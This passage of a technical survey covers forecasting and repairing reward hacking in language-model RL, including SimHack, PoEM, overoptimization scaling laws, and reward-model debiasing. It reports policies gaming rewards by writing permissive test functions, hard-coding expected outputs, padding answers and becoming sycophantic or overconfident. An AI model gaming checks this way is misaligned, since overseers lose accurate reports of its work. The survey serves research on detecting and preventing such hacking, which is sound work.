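To find features that spread because they accompany quality, Hahm and colleagues suggest looking for prompts on which the policy writes two distinct kinds of response, one scoring much higher. They sampled 512 responses to each of 200 prompts and tested whether a language model's activations formed separate clusters that matched the rewards. The test flagged 50 prompts for the policy with the "AI" habit and 2 for an ordinary policy. The most common two-word phrase in the 50 prompts was "can you", which they had trained the policy to react to. Only 44% of the flagged prompts contained it, though, so a flag is just a reason to read the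 responses to that prompt.

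## Predicting the full run from small runs

A pilot run shows what one small policy learned in a few hundred steps, but developers usually want to know about a larger policy and a longer run. It would help them to forecast which feature the policy will exploit, when that feature will become common, and how much worse the responses will get. An auditor may be able to make one of these forecasts without the others. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, for example, the policy came to mention "AI" in every response while its answers improved, so a forecast of quality would not have revealed this pattern.

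### Gao and colleagues' curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how much harm optimizing against a flawed reward model does in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with this "gold" model and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the policies' responses with the gold model.

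The gold reward rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy reward kept rising. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the researchers found that the gold reward followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted numbers that depend on the method and the reward model, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning.

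Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats of KL divergence. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula still held.

An auditor could try the same thing with a pilot, using an independent evaluator in place of the gold model. Dividing the best-of-n formula by $d$ gives a straight line, $\alpha - \beta d$, which two measurements determine. Suppose the evaluator's score rises by 0.988 at n = 16 and by 1.147 at n = 64. Then $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, which puts the peak at $d = 2.5$, or n of about 1,400. If the measurement at n = 64 is 0.05 lower, the predicted peak moves to n of about 180. A reliable forecast therefore needs measurements at many values of n, over many prompts.

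Forecasts for reinforcement learning are more fragile because the predicted peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41. Gao and colleagues also say that their formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to the starting policy, where most of a short pilot run takes place.

KL divergence is a poor measure for applying best-of-n results to reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning moved the policy much further for the same change in gold reward. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. So if a best-of-n pilot starts to lose quality once the proxy reward has risen by 2 points, a developer should watch for a decline at a similar rise in the full run. Predicting when the full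 run will reach that point is harder, since the researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

The curves also can't show flaws that the gold model shares with the proxy. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. And because the curves describe a single score, they don't show which feature caused a decline.

### What later work changed

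Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly identical. If that were true in general, a small policy could stand in for a large one.

Later results conflict with this and with each other. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied direct preference optimization and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model. They trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, well, and a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well. But under the same settings, the smallest policy moved further from its starting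 point, and its win rate began to decline almost immediately.

The smaller policy's changes in probability also followed response length much more closely than the larger policies' did. The researchers suggest that a policy with limited capacity relies more on simple features. A small pilot run might therefore exaggerate length bias, though nobody has checked whether this carries over to training against a separate reward model.

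In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that larger policies declined first. They trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges to compare fresh pairs of each policy's responses. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge measured quality. When the training judges reasoned before giving a verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy near step 320, while the smaller policies peaked near the end of training. A pilot run on one of the smaller policies could therefore have finished without showing the decline seen in the larger ones.

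The two studies measure training progress differently, one by KL divergence and the other by training steps, and they use different training methods. Either difference could explain the disagreement. For now, there is no reliable correction for policy size.

Raychev and colleagues also show that a short pilot can rank two reward models in the wrong order. They trained the 4-billion-parameter policy against a reasoning judge that they had fine-tuned on story preferences, and again against the same kind of judge without fine-tuning. The policy trained against the fine-tuned judge peaked at an Elo rating (a summary of many pairwise comparisons) of 803, higher than the other policy ever reached. By step 460 it had dropped to 501, behind the other policy's 542. Stopping both runs at the first policy's peak would have ranked the fine-tuned judge higher.

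The amount of preference data matters too, and Gao and colleagues found no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of labeled comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developers allow. They derived this for responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. They then tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

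Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the ceiling slowly. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 11%. The law also implies that a KL budget much larger than $\log M$ brings no further gain and risks over-optimization. Developers can't get an exact budget from it, because the full version includes a term they don't normally know, for how well comparisons on one prompt inform the reward on another.

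### Simulating when hacking takes over

Deng and colleagues try to forecast the onset of hacking, which they define as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses exploit the reward. Their method, SimHack, simulates how often the planned policy would behave in different ways on each training prompt, without training that policy.

In the experiments, policies write code for LeetCode problems. The reward gives 0.5 for code that compiles and another 3 for passing the tests. In the main environment, the prompt mentions a test function but doesn't show it, so the policy can write its own version that accepts anything. A detector labels each response as correct, hacking, or other.

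A forecast works like this:

1. Before training, sample the policy's responses to every prompt and record the share in each category.
2. Take the prompts that the planned training recipe schedules for the next step, and draw a category at random for each response the policy would write.
3. Compare each simulated response's reward with the others for the same prompt, as GRPO does.
4. Use these comparisons to update the category probabilities for all the prompts, including those outside the current batch.
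5. Repeat to the end of the planned run, then repeat the whole simulation many times to get a range of onset times.

The simulator stores each prompt's probabilities as log-odds relative to "other". Let $\Delta_t$ hold the changes in those log-odds since training began. Leaving out some smoothing across steps, the update is

$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta_t\,(A_t \odot \Delta_t + b_t)$$

where $\eta_t$ follows the learning rate and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. $A_t$ strengthens or weakens changes that have already happened, and $b_t$ adds new ones. Both depend on the responses in the current batch. For instance, take a problem on which the policy hacks 2% of the time and is correct 30% of the time. If the log-odds of hacking rise by 3 and nothing else changes, the hacking share becomes 29%. If they rise by 4, it becomes 53%.

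The simulator has to learn how much a success on one problem changes behavior on another. It gives each prompt and behavior one set of numbers for the influence it has and another for the influence it receives. The researchers fit these numbers by choosing the values that make the behavior recorded in real training runs as likely as possible.

### How well the simulation did

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe. They then forecast the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes that varied the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per prompt. For each recipe, they compared the forecast with ten real runs that they had not used to fit the simulator.

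As a baseline, the researchers used five of the ten real runs to predict the other five, and averaged the results over 100 random splits:

| Forecast | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the target recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

SimHack's error was about half that of the baseline, which used real runs. One reason is that onset varies a great deal from run to run, so the median of five runs is a noisy estimate. The way the test splits the ten runs also adds to the baseline's error. When one half happens to contain the late onsets, the other contains the early ones, so the halves differ more than two fresh sets of runs would on average. If the test had used averages instead of medians, the baseline's error would have been exactly twice that of a forecast equal to the average of all ten runs. SimHack therefore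 did roughly as well as a forecast made after seeing all ten. That is a very good result, but it doesn't mean that simulations are more informative than real runs.

Both methods had zero error on one of the eight recipes. That recipe used a lower learning rate, and hacking probably never reached half of the responses. The researchers record the final step as the onset for such runs, which would explain the zero error. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

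SimHack had less of an advantage in predicting early onsets. In forecasting the 20th percentile, it scored 0.079 and the real runs scored 0.083, where lower is better. This is unfortunate because anyone trying to stop training before hacking takes over cares more about an unusually early onset than a typical one.

Using small runs to predict the full run can save compute when there are many recipes to compare. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while a single run of the larger model took about 49, so five real runs of each recipe would have taken nearly 2,000. But the first step also takes compute. The researchers sampled 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems, about a million in all, which is as many as roughly 20 ordinary runs of the larger model generate. Sampling takes less compute than training, and the same samples can be reused for every recipe that starts from the same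 policy.

They also used the simulator to choose between training schedules. They simulated a collection of problem orders, then trained real policies on four promising ones. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four simpler orders. Putting the easy problems first led to earlier hacking than many other orders did, perhaps because the hard problems, where few honest solutions compete with the hacks, then came last.

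### Why the initial hacking rate wasn't enough

In Deng and colleagues' comparisons, how often a policy hacked before training did not reliably predict how soon it would hack most of the time. In one comparison, the policy with the higher initial rate took substantially longer to reach onset. The same starting policy could also have very different onsets under different recipes.

This seems to conflict with the planted-word runs, in which Prime Intellect found that words with higher base rates generally spread sooner. But those runs changed only the rewarded word and kept the model, the prompt and the rest of the recipe the same. Changing how the reward scored the main task could double the time the same word took to spread. The base rate is therefore useful for comparing features within one planned run, but not for comparing different policies or recipes.

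An average hack rate also doesn't show which problems the hacks occur on. If a policy samples 16 responses to a problem it never solves honestly, and all of them compile but only one hacks successfully, GRPO gives that hack a normalized reward of about 3.9. On a problem where eight honest solutions also pass, the same hack gets about 0.9. Two policies that both hack 1% of the time could therefore learn to hack at very different speeds, depending on whether their hacks occur on hard or easy problems. SimHack can account for this because it keeps separate probabilities for each problem.

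Even the most common kind of bad response before training may not be the one that spreads. In a second environment, the reward accepted any code that passed the examples printed in the prompt. Flawed but genuine attempts were much more common before training than code that just listed the expected outputs, but code that listed the outputs eventually took over.

### The distance from coding to a learned reward

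The main test covers a single loophole. For the second environment, the researchers refitted the simulator on five small runs from that environment, so they haven't shown that what it learns about one exploit applies to another. The simulator also learns separate numbers for each problem, so every forecast has to use problems from the same pool.

The larger obstacle for an auditor is having to specify what SimHack should count. The researchers knew both loopholes in advance and had a detector for each. With a learned reward model, an auditor would first have to find a feature such as unearned praise, through paired tests or an automated search, and then build a reliable detector for it. The reward would also vary continuously instead of being mostly all or nothing. The method could still work, and bold text would be an easy feature to start with, but the published tests don't include a learned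 reward.

Onset is also a measure of frequency, not harm. The detector counts a response as hacking if the policy writes a dishonest test function, even when its solution to the problem is correct. (Probing a policy during training can give early warning of hacking as well, but only after the expensive run has started.)

### Previewing a policy by combining others

Hamidieh and colleagues propose PoEM, a method meant to produce the policy itself so that developers can read its responses before training it. PoEM needs several policies trained from the same reference model on different rewards.

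The idea follows from the formula for the optimal policy. For a policy $\pi_k$ trained on reward $r_k$, the log-ratio $\log \pi_k - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ equals $r_k/\beta$ plus a constant for each prompt. If a new reward is a weighted sum of the old rewards, its optimal policy must have the same weighted sum of log-ratios:

$$\log \pi_{\text{new}} = \log \pi_{\text{ref}} + \sum_k \alpha_k\,(\log \pi_k - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \text{constant}$$

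In practice, PoEM applies this rule to one token at a time. Suppose the reference model has a 2% probability of opening a bold phrase at some point, and two trained policies have probabilities of 8% and 4%. With weights of one half each, the combined policy's probability is about 5.7%.

For a new reward model, PoEM has to estimate how much weight to give each existing policy. It scores several responses to each of a few hundred prompts with the new reward model and subtracts each prompt's average score. It then uses regression to find the weights that best predict these centered scores from the existing policies' log-ratios. The coverage score is the regression's $R^2$ on held-out prompts. A high score means the existing policies already move in the direction the new reward favors, while a low score means the preview is probably unreliable.

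### Forecasting a run on a larger reward model

The most relevant test used Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model in which Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found the preference for triple spaces. Hamidieh and colleagues trained five policies on smaller reward models from the same family, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They then combined these policies to predict the policy that PPO would produce with Skywork-V2-8B, which they used only to score the sample responses.

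The combined policy gained as much reward as the real one. On 325 of 347 prompts, it was also closer to the real policy, by KL divergence, than a second PPO run on the same reward model. All the policies had 0.6 billion parameters, so the forecast is across reward model sizes, not policy sizes.

This was also an easy case, because the five smaller reward models had learned from the same preference data as the large one. The best of them alone explained 84% of the within-prompt variation in the large model's scores. Combining nine policies trained on reward models from other groups recovered only 60% of the gain in reward, less than the 70% recovered by best-of-16 sampling from the untrained policy. These figures come from a single target reward model.

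To test the coverage score more widely, the researchers left out one policy at a time from three collections and predicted it from the rest. They counted a prediction as a failure if it recovered less than half of the reward gain and was no closer to the real policy than the reference model was. Of the 23 predictions with better coverage, 3 failed, compared with 15 of the other 27.

Most of these rewards were simple formulas, such as average word length. The other ten were learned reward models, and their coverage all fell below the threshold that the researchers used for the formulas, so the researchers divided them at the median coverage. Median recovery was 60% in the half with better coverage and 43% in the half with worse. In another set of four reward models, coverage was close to zero, yet PoEM recovered 56% to 83% of the gain. An auditor can use coverage to rank forecasts from the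 same set of policies but can't rely on a fixed cutoff.

PoEM is more reliable when developers reweight rewards they have already used. For 11 weighted combinations of learned rewards, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, it recovered 78% to 108% of the gain.

### Why a good preview can miss an exploit

A method that matches a policy's average reward may still miss its unwanted behaviors. Hamidieh and colleagues say they haven't tested whether PoEM predicts unintended effects, including rare failures that don't appear in the sample responses. They also explain how such a failure could leave the coverage score unchanged.

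A sample of 1,600 responses has about an 85% chance of missing an exploit that appears in one response in 10,000. If that exploit adds 5 points of reward, the theoretical optimum under a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.5$ would still use it in 69% of responses. A real run might never find the exploit, but if it did, neither the coverage score nor the preview would have given warning.

The choice of policies adds to the uncertainty. For the collection of ten learned reward models, the researchers dropped any policy that used a single surface feature, such as emojis, in at least half of its responses. This filter makes sense for building a set of useful policies to combine, but it removes the outcomes an auditor would want to predict.

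A direct test would take little extra work for anyone who already has the policies. The auditor would sample responses from the combined policy and the real one, measure length, bold text, flattery and other suspected features in both, and check whether the combined policy had changed in the same direction. In the closest existing result, PoEM predicted trained policies' accuracy on math problems to within 1.3 percentage points and their average response length to within 15 tokens. But the reward explicitly favored short answers, so the change in length was intended.

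### The same rise in exploitation at three sizes

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares policy sizes more directly. A rubric is a list of criteria for answering a particular prompt. A language model, the verifier, checks which criteria each response meets, and the policy's reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The researchers trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier.

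Every 25 steps, three stronger judges checked the criteria that the verifier had just started to credit. The exploitation rate is the weighted share that all three rejected. If the policy gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the judges unanimously reject four of them, the rate is 40%. Criteria that the policy already met before training don't count, so the rate describes what the policy is learning now.

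The exploitation rate began near 39% for all three policies and rose by about 25 percentage points in each. The larger policies earned higher scores from the stronger judges, but the undeserved share of their new credit grew about as much as the smallest policy's. In this setting, the smallest policy's exploitation rate would have predicted the largest one's quite well, using about a fifth of the GPU time.

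That fifth assumes a full-length run. A pilot on the 7-billion-parameter policy that stopped at the first measurement would have measured a rate of 39%, but the rate later reached 65%. A small policy could replace a large one here, but it still had to be trained for the full run. Each size was also run only once, and all three policies came from the Qwen2.5 family.

Model family may matter more than size. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to teach models to exploit coding tasks, using about 750 problems and 26 types of exploit. Qwen models learned to hack very slowly through reinforcement learning unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for exploits. In separate fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalized hacking to new problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. A small Qwen run that shows no hacking is therefore weak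 evidence that a model from a different family won't hack.

Mahmoud and colleagues also have some evidence on which errors a policy will exploit. They sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups. In 36% of them, the response met only part of the criterion. In 35%, the verifier credited something the response had only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related idea in place of the right one. These shares hardly changed over the course of training. They were also nearly the same for the weaker verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many such errors. Reading the early errors would have given a good idea of the later ones, at least in terms of these three broad groups.

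Forecasts of severity still depend on the measure used. With the stronger verifier, the exploitation rate on medical questions stayed between 15% and 21% and didn't trend upward. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained 7-billion-parameter policy to the original on 86% of prompts, but without the rubric the same judges preferred the original on 78%. The trained policy covered more points, but its answers were longer and contained more errors. Someone tracking only the exploitation rate would have expected a much better outcome.

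### Which forecasts hold for learned reward models

The evidence for learned reward models is strongest on how much reward and quality will change. Gao and colleagues' curves and PoEM's forecasts of reward gain both come from learned proxies. Even so, an auditor should give a range for the point of decline rather than a single step, because small measurement errors can move the predicted peak far. The rubric results also concern severity, but their reward comes from a prompted language model rather than a trained scalar reward model.

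There is much less evidence about timing. SimHack and the planted-word runs are the only studies here that time the spread of a particular exploit, and both use programmatic rewards. For learned rewards, the available forecasts concern the point at which overall quality peaks, which may come before or after a feature becomes common. Nobody has a tested way to predict, for example, when flattery will appear in half of the responses.

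Two studies partly support forecasting which feature will spread. For learned reward models, Shapira and colleagues predicted whether sycophancy would increase or decrease, though only under best-of-n. Lyu and colleagues predicted the first exploit when a language model judge provided the reward. Both methods compare features that the researchers had already named, and neither study trained a policy on a scalar reward model to check the ranking. It is reasonable to use such a ranking to decide which features to monitor most closely in the full run, but not to exclude the others from monitoring.

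## Fixing a bias and testing again

Once an auditor has confirmed a bias, developers can repair the reward model, change the training run, or accept the bias and monitor it. These options differ in cost and in what they can break:

| Option | Main cost | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Change the preference data and retrain | New or reweighted data and another training run | Accuracy on other kinds of prompts |
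| Correct the scores afterward | Seconds of computation | The ranking of responses to the same prompt |
| Edit the activations or the reward head | Access to the weights and examples of the feature | Useful signals that share the edited direction |
| Change the training prompts | Little | The policy's behavior on topics the developers leave out |
| Raise the KL penalty | Slower improvement | Wanted changes as well as unwanted ones |
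| Accept the bias and monitor it | A detector and a rule for stopping the run | The policy, if the feature spreads later than the pilot suggested |

Raising the KL penalty is simple, but it weakens the effect of every reward difference, so the policy also learns less of what the developers want. Using the system prompt to tell the model to avoid the feature is unreliable. When Prime Intellect told its 1B model not to write about metals, "silver" spread sooner.

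### Changing the preference data

Developers can balance the preference data so that the longer response isn't usually the chosen one. In a 2024 experiment by Singhal and colleagues, which Lamparth and colleagues review, balancing reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13 on one dataset. But the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On another dataset, accuracy fell by 6.9 points and balancing only reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62.

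A reward model can also learn a length bias from data with no explicit preference for length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* reports a correlation of 0.53 between reward and length for an ordinary model trained on such data. Some developers therefore change the training method. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes ODIN, which trains separate outputs for quality and length and discards the length output before policy training. The paper notes that such methods generally address a single bias, which someone has to identify first.

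A more precise option is to give each preference pair its own weight. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) sampled many slightly altered copies of a trained reward model and recorded their losses on each training pair and on the easy, normal and hard comparisons in *RM-Bench*. If the loss on a pair tends to rise and fall with the loss on the hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should improve accuracy on them. The researchers calculated the smallest changes to the pairs' weights that would make the model rely less on style, then retrained it. About 5% of the pairs got negative weights, so they swapped the labels on those pairs.

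The table shows the accuracy of a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, averaged over five training runs:

| Test | Original weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| *RM-Bench*, easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| *RM-Bench*, normal | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| *RM-Bench*, hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% |
| Easy comparisons on safety prompts that deserve an answer | 96.3% | 52.2% |

The new weights reduced the dependence on style but hardly changed overall accuracy on *RM-Bench*. The last row shows the most serious side effect. On those prompts, the right response is a full answer and the wrong one is often a short refusal, so a reward model that has learned to penalize length can score the refusal higher. Wang and colleagues traced most of this loss to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal. A second version, with separate goals for each kind of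 prompt, lost only 5.6 points on the easy comparisons and gained 10.2 on the hard ones, but lost 4.3 on RewardBench 2. The researchers used *RM-Bench* both to calculate the weights and to measure the result, so the gain on unrelated data may be smaller.

### Subtracting the expected reward for each length

Post-hoc calibration leaves the reward model alone and corrects its scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a reward is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length $c(x)$:

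$$r(x) = r^*(x) + b(c(x))$$

They plot the rewards of many responses against their lengths and fit a smooth curve $\hat r(c)$. The fit uses locally weighted regression, which draws a short line around each length from nearby responses and gives outliers less influence. The corrected difference between two responses is

$$r(x_1) - r(x_2) - \big[\hat r(c(x_1)) - \hat r(c(x_2))\big]$$

Suppose the average reward is 2.0 at 100 words and 3.2 at 300 words. A 100-word answer that scores 2.6 is 0.6 above the average for its length, and a 300-word answer that scores 3.4 is only 0.2 above. The correction therefore ranks the shorter answer higher, even though its original score is lower.

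Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on a single processor. Across 33 reward models, the method raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 2.93 points, compared with 2.18 for a fixed penalty per character. Applying the penalty and then the calibration raised it by 3.11 points. Huang and colleagues also used corrected rewards to choose training pairs for direct preference optimization. With Llama-3-8B and the reward model FsfairX, the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 51.4%, compared with 41.8% for the original rewards. Its responses averaged 1,867 characters instead of 2,404.

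The method assumes that longer responses are no better on average than shorter ones. If they are better, it subtracts some of the reward for quality. The method includes a constant that controls how much of the estimated bias to remove.

Fitting one curve to many prompts can also create a penalty on length that wasn't there before. Suppose a reward model's scores don't depend on length. It gives 1.0 to trivia answers of 20 and 60 words, and 6.0 to coding answers of 300 and 400 words. A straight line fitted to these four points rises by about 0.015 per word. Subtracting this line from the scores puts the 400-word coding answer 1.5 points behind the 300-word one.

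Lamparth and colleagues found this problem in practice. Calibration was the method, mentioned in the section on probes, that nearly eliminated the pooled correlation between reward and length but not the correlation within prompts. The table gives the within-prompt correlations before and after calibration, and the accuracy of the solutions each model chose from 64 attempts at a math problem:

| Reward model | AlpacaEval correlation | Math correlation | Math accuracy |
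|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 0.297 → 0.015 | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 0.030 → 0.146 | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 0.022 → 0.112 | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | −0.005 → 0.134 | 71.9% → 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | −0.024 → 0.074 | 65.8% → 66.2% |

Calibration helped DeBERTa, which had the strongest length bias, but made all four newer models depend more on length in math problems. Huang and colleagues, whose training pairs also compared responses to the same prompt, may have got better results because both of their reward models had already shown a severe preference for length. Before using calibration, developers should check that the bias exists within prompts. Lamparth and colleagues recommend estimating corrections from rewards centered within each prompt, which avoids the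 error in the trivia and coding example.

### BiasReducer

Editing a reward model from the inside can avoid a single curve for all prompts. Null-space projection and SteerRM both do this, but somebody has to choose the bias in advance. BiasReducer chooses among seven candidates: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, change only the weights $w$ of the reward head:

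1. Train a network similar to an SAE on the activation differences between chosen and rejected responses, with one coordinate reserved for each candidate feature. Text measurements and controlled rewrites give each coordinate its meaning.
2. For each feature, find the direction $C$ in which the activations vary with its coordinate.
3. Reduce the reward head's weight along that direction:

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C}{C^\top C}\,C$$

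4. Try twelve values of $\lambda$ between 0.125 and 2. Keep the one that changes the rewards most without costing more than two points of accuracy on held-out preference pairs.
5. Given a new set of responses, rank the features by how strongly the rewards vary with them and how much each edit would change the rewards. Combine up to four edits.

With $\lambda = 1$, step 3 is the same edit as null-space projection along $C$. Step 5 uses no preference labels, so an auditor could run it on responses from the planned policy.

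The table gives average accuracy over five reward models. Both retraining methods fine-tuned the same models on additional preference pairs.

| Version | *RM-Bench*, hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.5% | 32.8% | 67.0% |
| Retrained with RRM, a data augmentation method | 56.8% | 37.6% | 71.6% |
| Retrained on pairs edited for the seven features | 54.5% | 37.0% | 70.5% |
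| BiasReducer | 60.8% | 50.8% | 73.9% |

These gains don't rule out overcorrection. In every Arena-StyleConflict pair, people preferred the shorter response, so a reward model that always chose the shorter one would score 100%. The hard comparisons in *RM-Bench* have a similar weakness. An auditor would also want results for pairs where the longer response is better, because several newer reward models already penalize length too much.

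Liu and colleagues then trained two small policies with GRPO, using either the original or the edited version of RM-Mistral-7B. Claude Sonnet 5 judged their responses to 100 held-out prompts:

| Policy | Reward used in training | Quality (1–10) | Needlessly verbose | Sycophantic | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
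| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

The edited reward produced less verbose policies than the original without lowering quality. The evidence on sycophancy is weaker, since the rates for Qwen3-4B correspond to about eight and four responses. The judge was also asked to check for unsupported confidence, but the published GRPO comparison includes no figures for it. This omission matters because correcting a length bias can make a policy overconfident.

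### Why removing one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth and colleagues use the term reward bias substitution for a repair that redirects optimization toward another spurious feature without improving the true reward. A simple case shows how this happens. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights $c$, and the features of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Training to the KL-regularized optimum then shifts the average features by $\Sigma c/\beta$. If a repair sets the weight on length, $c_L$, to zero, the average of any other feature $j$ changes by

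$$-\,\frac{\Sigma_{jL}\,c_L}{\beta}$$

where $\Sigma_{jL}$ is the covariance between that feature and length in the reference policy's responses.

If the policy's longer responses tend to contain more hedging, confidence and length have a negative covariance. Training with a reward model that favors length then makes responses longer and less confident. Removing the reward for length therefore makes the policy more confident, even though the reward for confidence hasn't changed.

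The effect on quality depends on the reference policy in the same way. In the table below, $c_L/\beta$ is 1 and the variance of length is 1, so the repair always lowers average length by 1. Only the covariances differ:

| Covariance of length with quality | Covariance of length with confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | Successful repair |
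| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Improvement with a side effect |
| +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | Bias substitution |
| +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | Overcorrection |

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish these four outcomes in general, even with access to the true reward. Their proof uses four reference policies and keeps the reward model, the repair and the test responses the same. Every benchmark score is then identical in all four cases, although the trained policies differ.

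The proof relies on test responses that don't come from the reference policy. In this simple case, an auditor who sampled from that policy could measure the covariances and predict the outcome. The covariances can change during real training, so it is more reliable to optimize a policy against each version of the reward model. A second theorem shows that comparing the two policies on the true reward and the other spurious features is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions of the outcomes. Measuring the true reward and deciding which features to track are harder.

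### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To demonstrate substitution, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against Skywork-V2-8B and subtracted $\lambda$ points of reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

| Measure | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
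| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open-ended questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of confidence as a sign of a correct answer | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

With the penalty at $\lambda = 8$, the policy got far more open-ended questions wrong and stated its answers with slightly more confidence. Training without the penalty caused neither change. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have approved the penalty.

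The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence that the penalty made the reward depend more on confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, but falling accuracy accounts for 15 of the additional 19 points. The accuracy estimate at $\lambda = 8$ is uncertain, with an interval from 29% to 52%. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't directly test whether the reward depended more on confidence after the penalty, and that they used only one reward model, one policy and one set of training prompts.

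Length is also linked to sycophancy. The researchers analyzed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people Reddit users judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favor endorsement, although sycophancy didn't rise significantly in the GRPO runs.

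None of the 30 published repairs in the survey came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Twelve improved the trained policy by some measure, but their developers hadn't tracked the other features that might have changed.

### Rerunning the tests and the pilot

After a repair, the auditor should repeat the paired tests, the automated search and the pilot run. The paired tests should use new prompts, since the repair may fit the old ones too closely. The pilot should include one run with the original reward model and one with the repaired model, both from the same starting policy.

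Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy in both runs, and repeating the comparison with a reference policy of a different lineage. They also recommend reporting the standard deviation of the rewards before and after the repair, because a smaller reward scale alone can make every bias look smaller.

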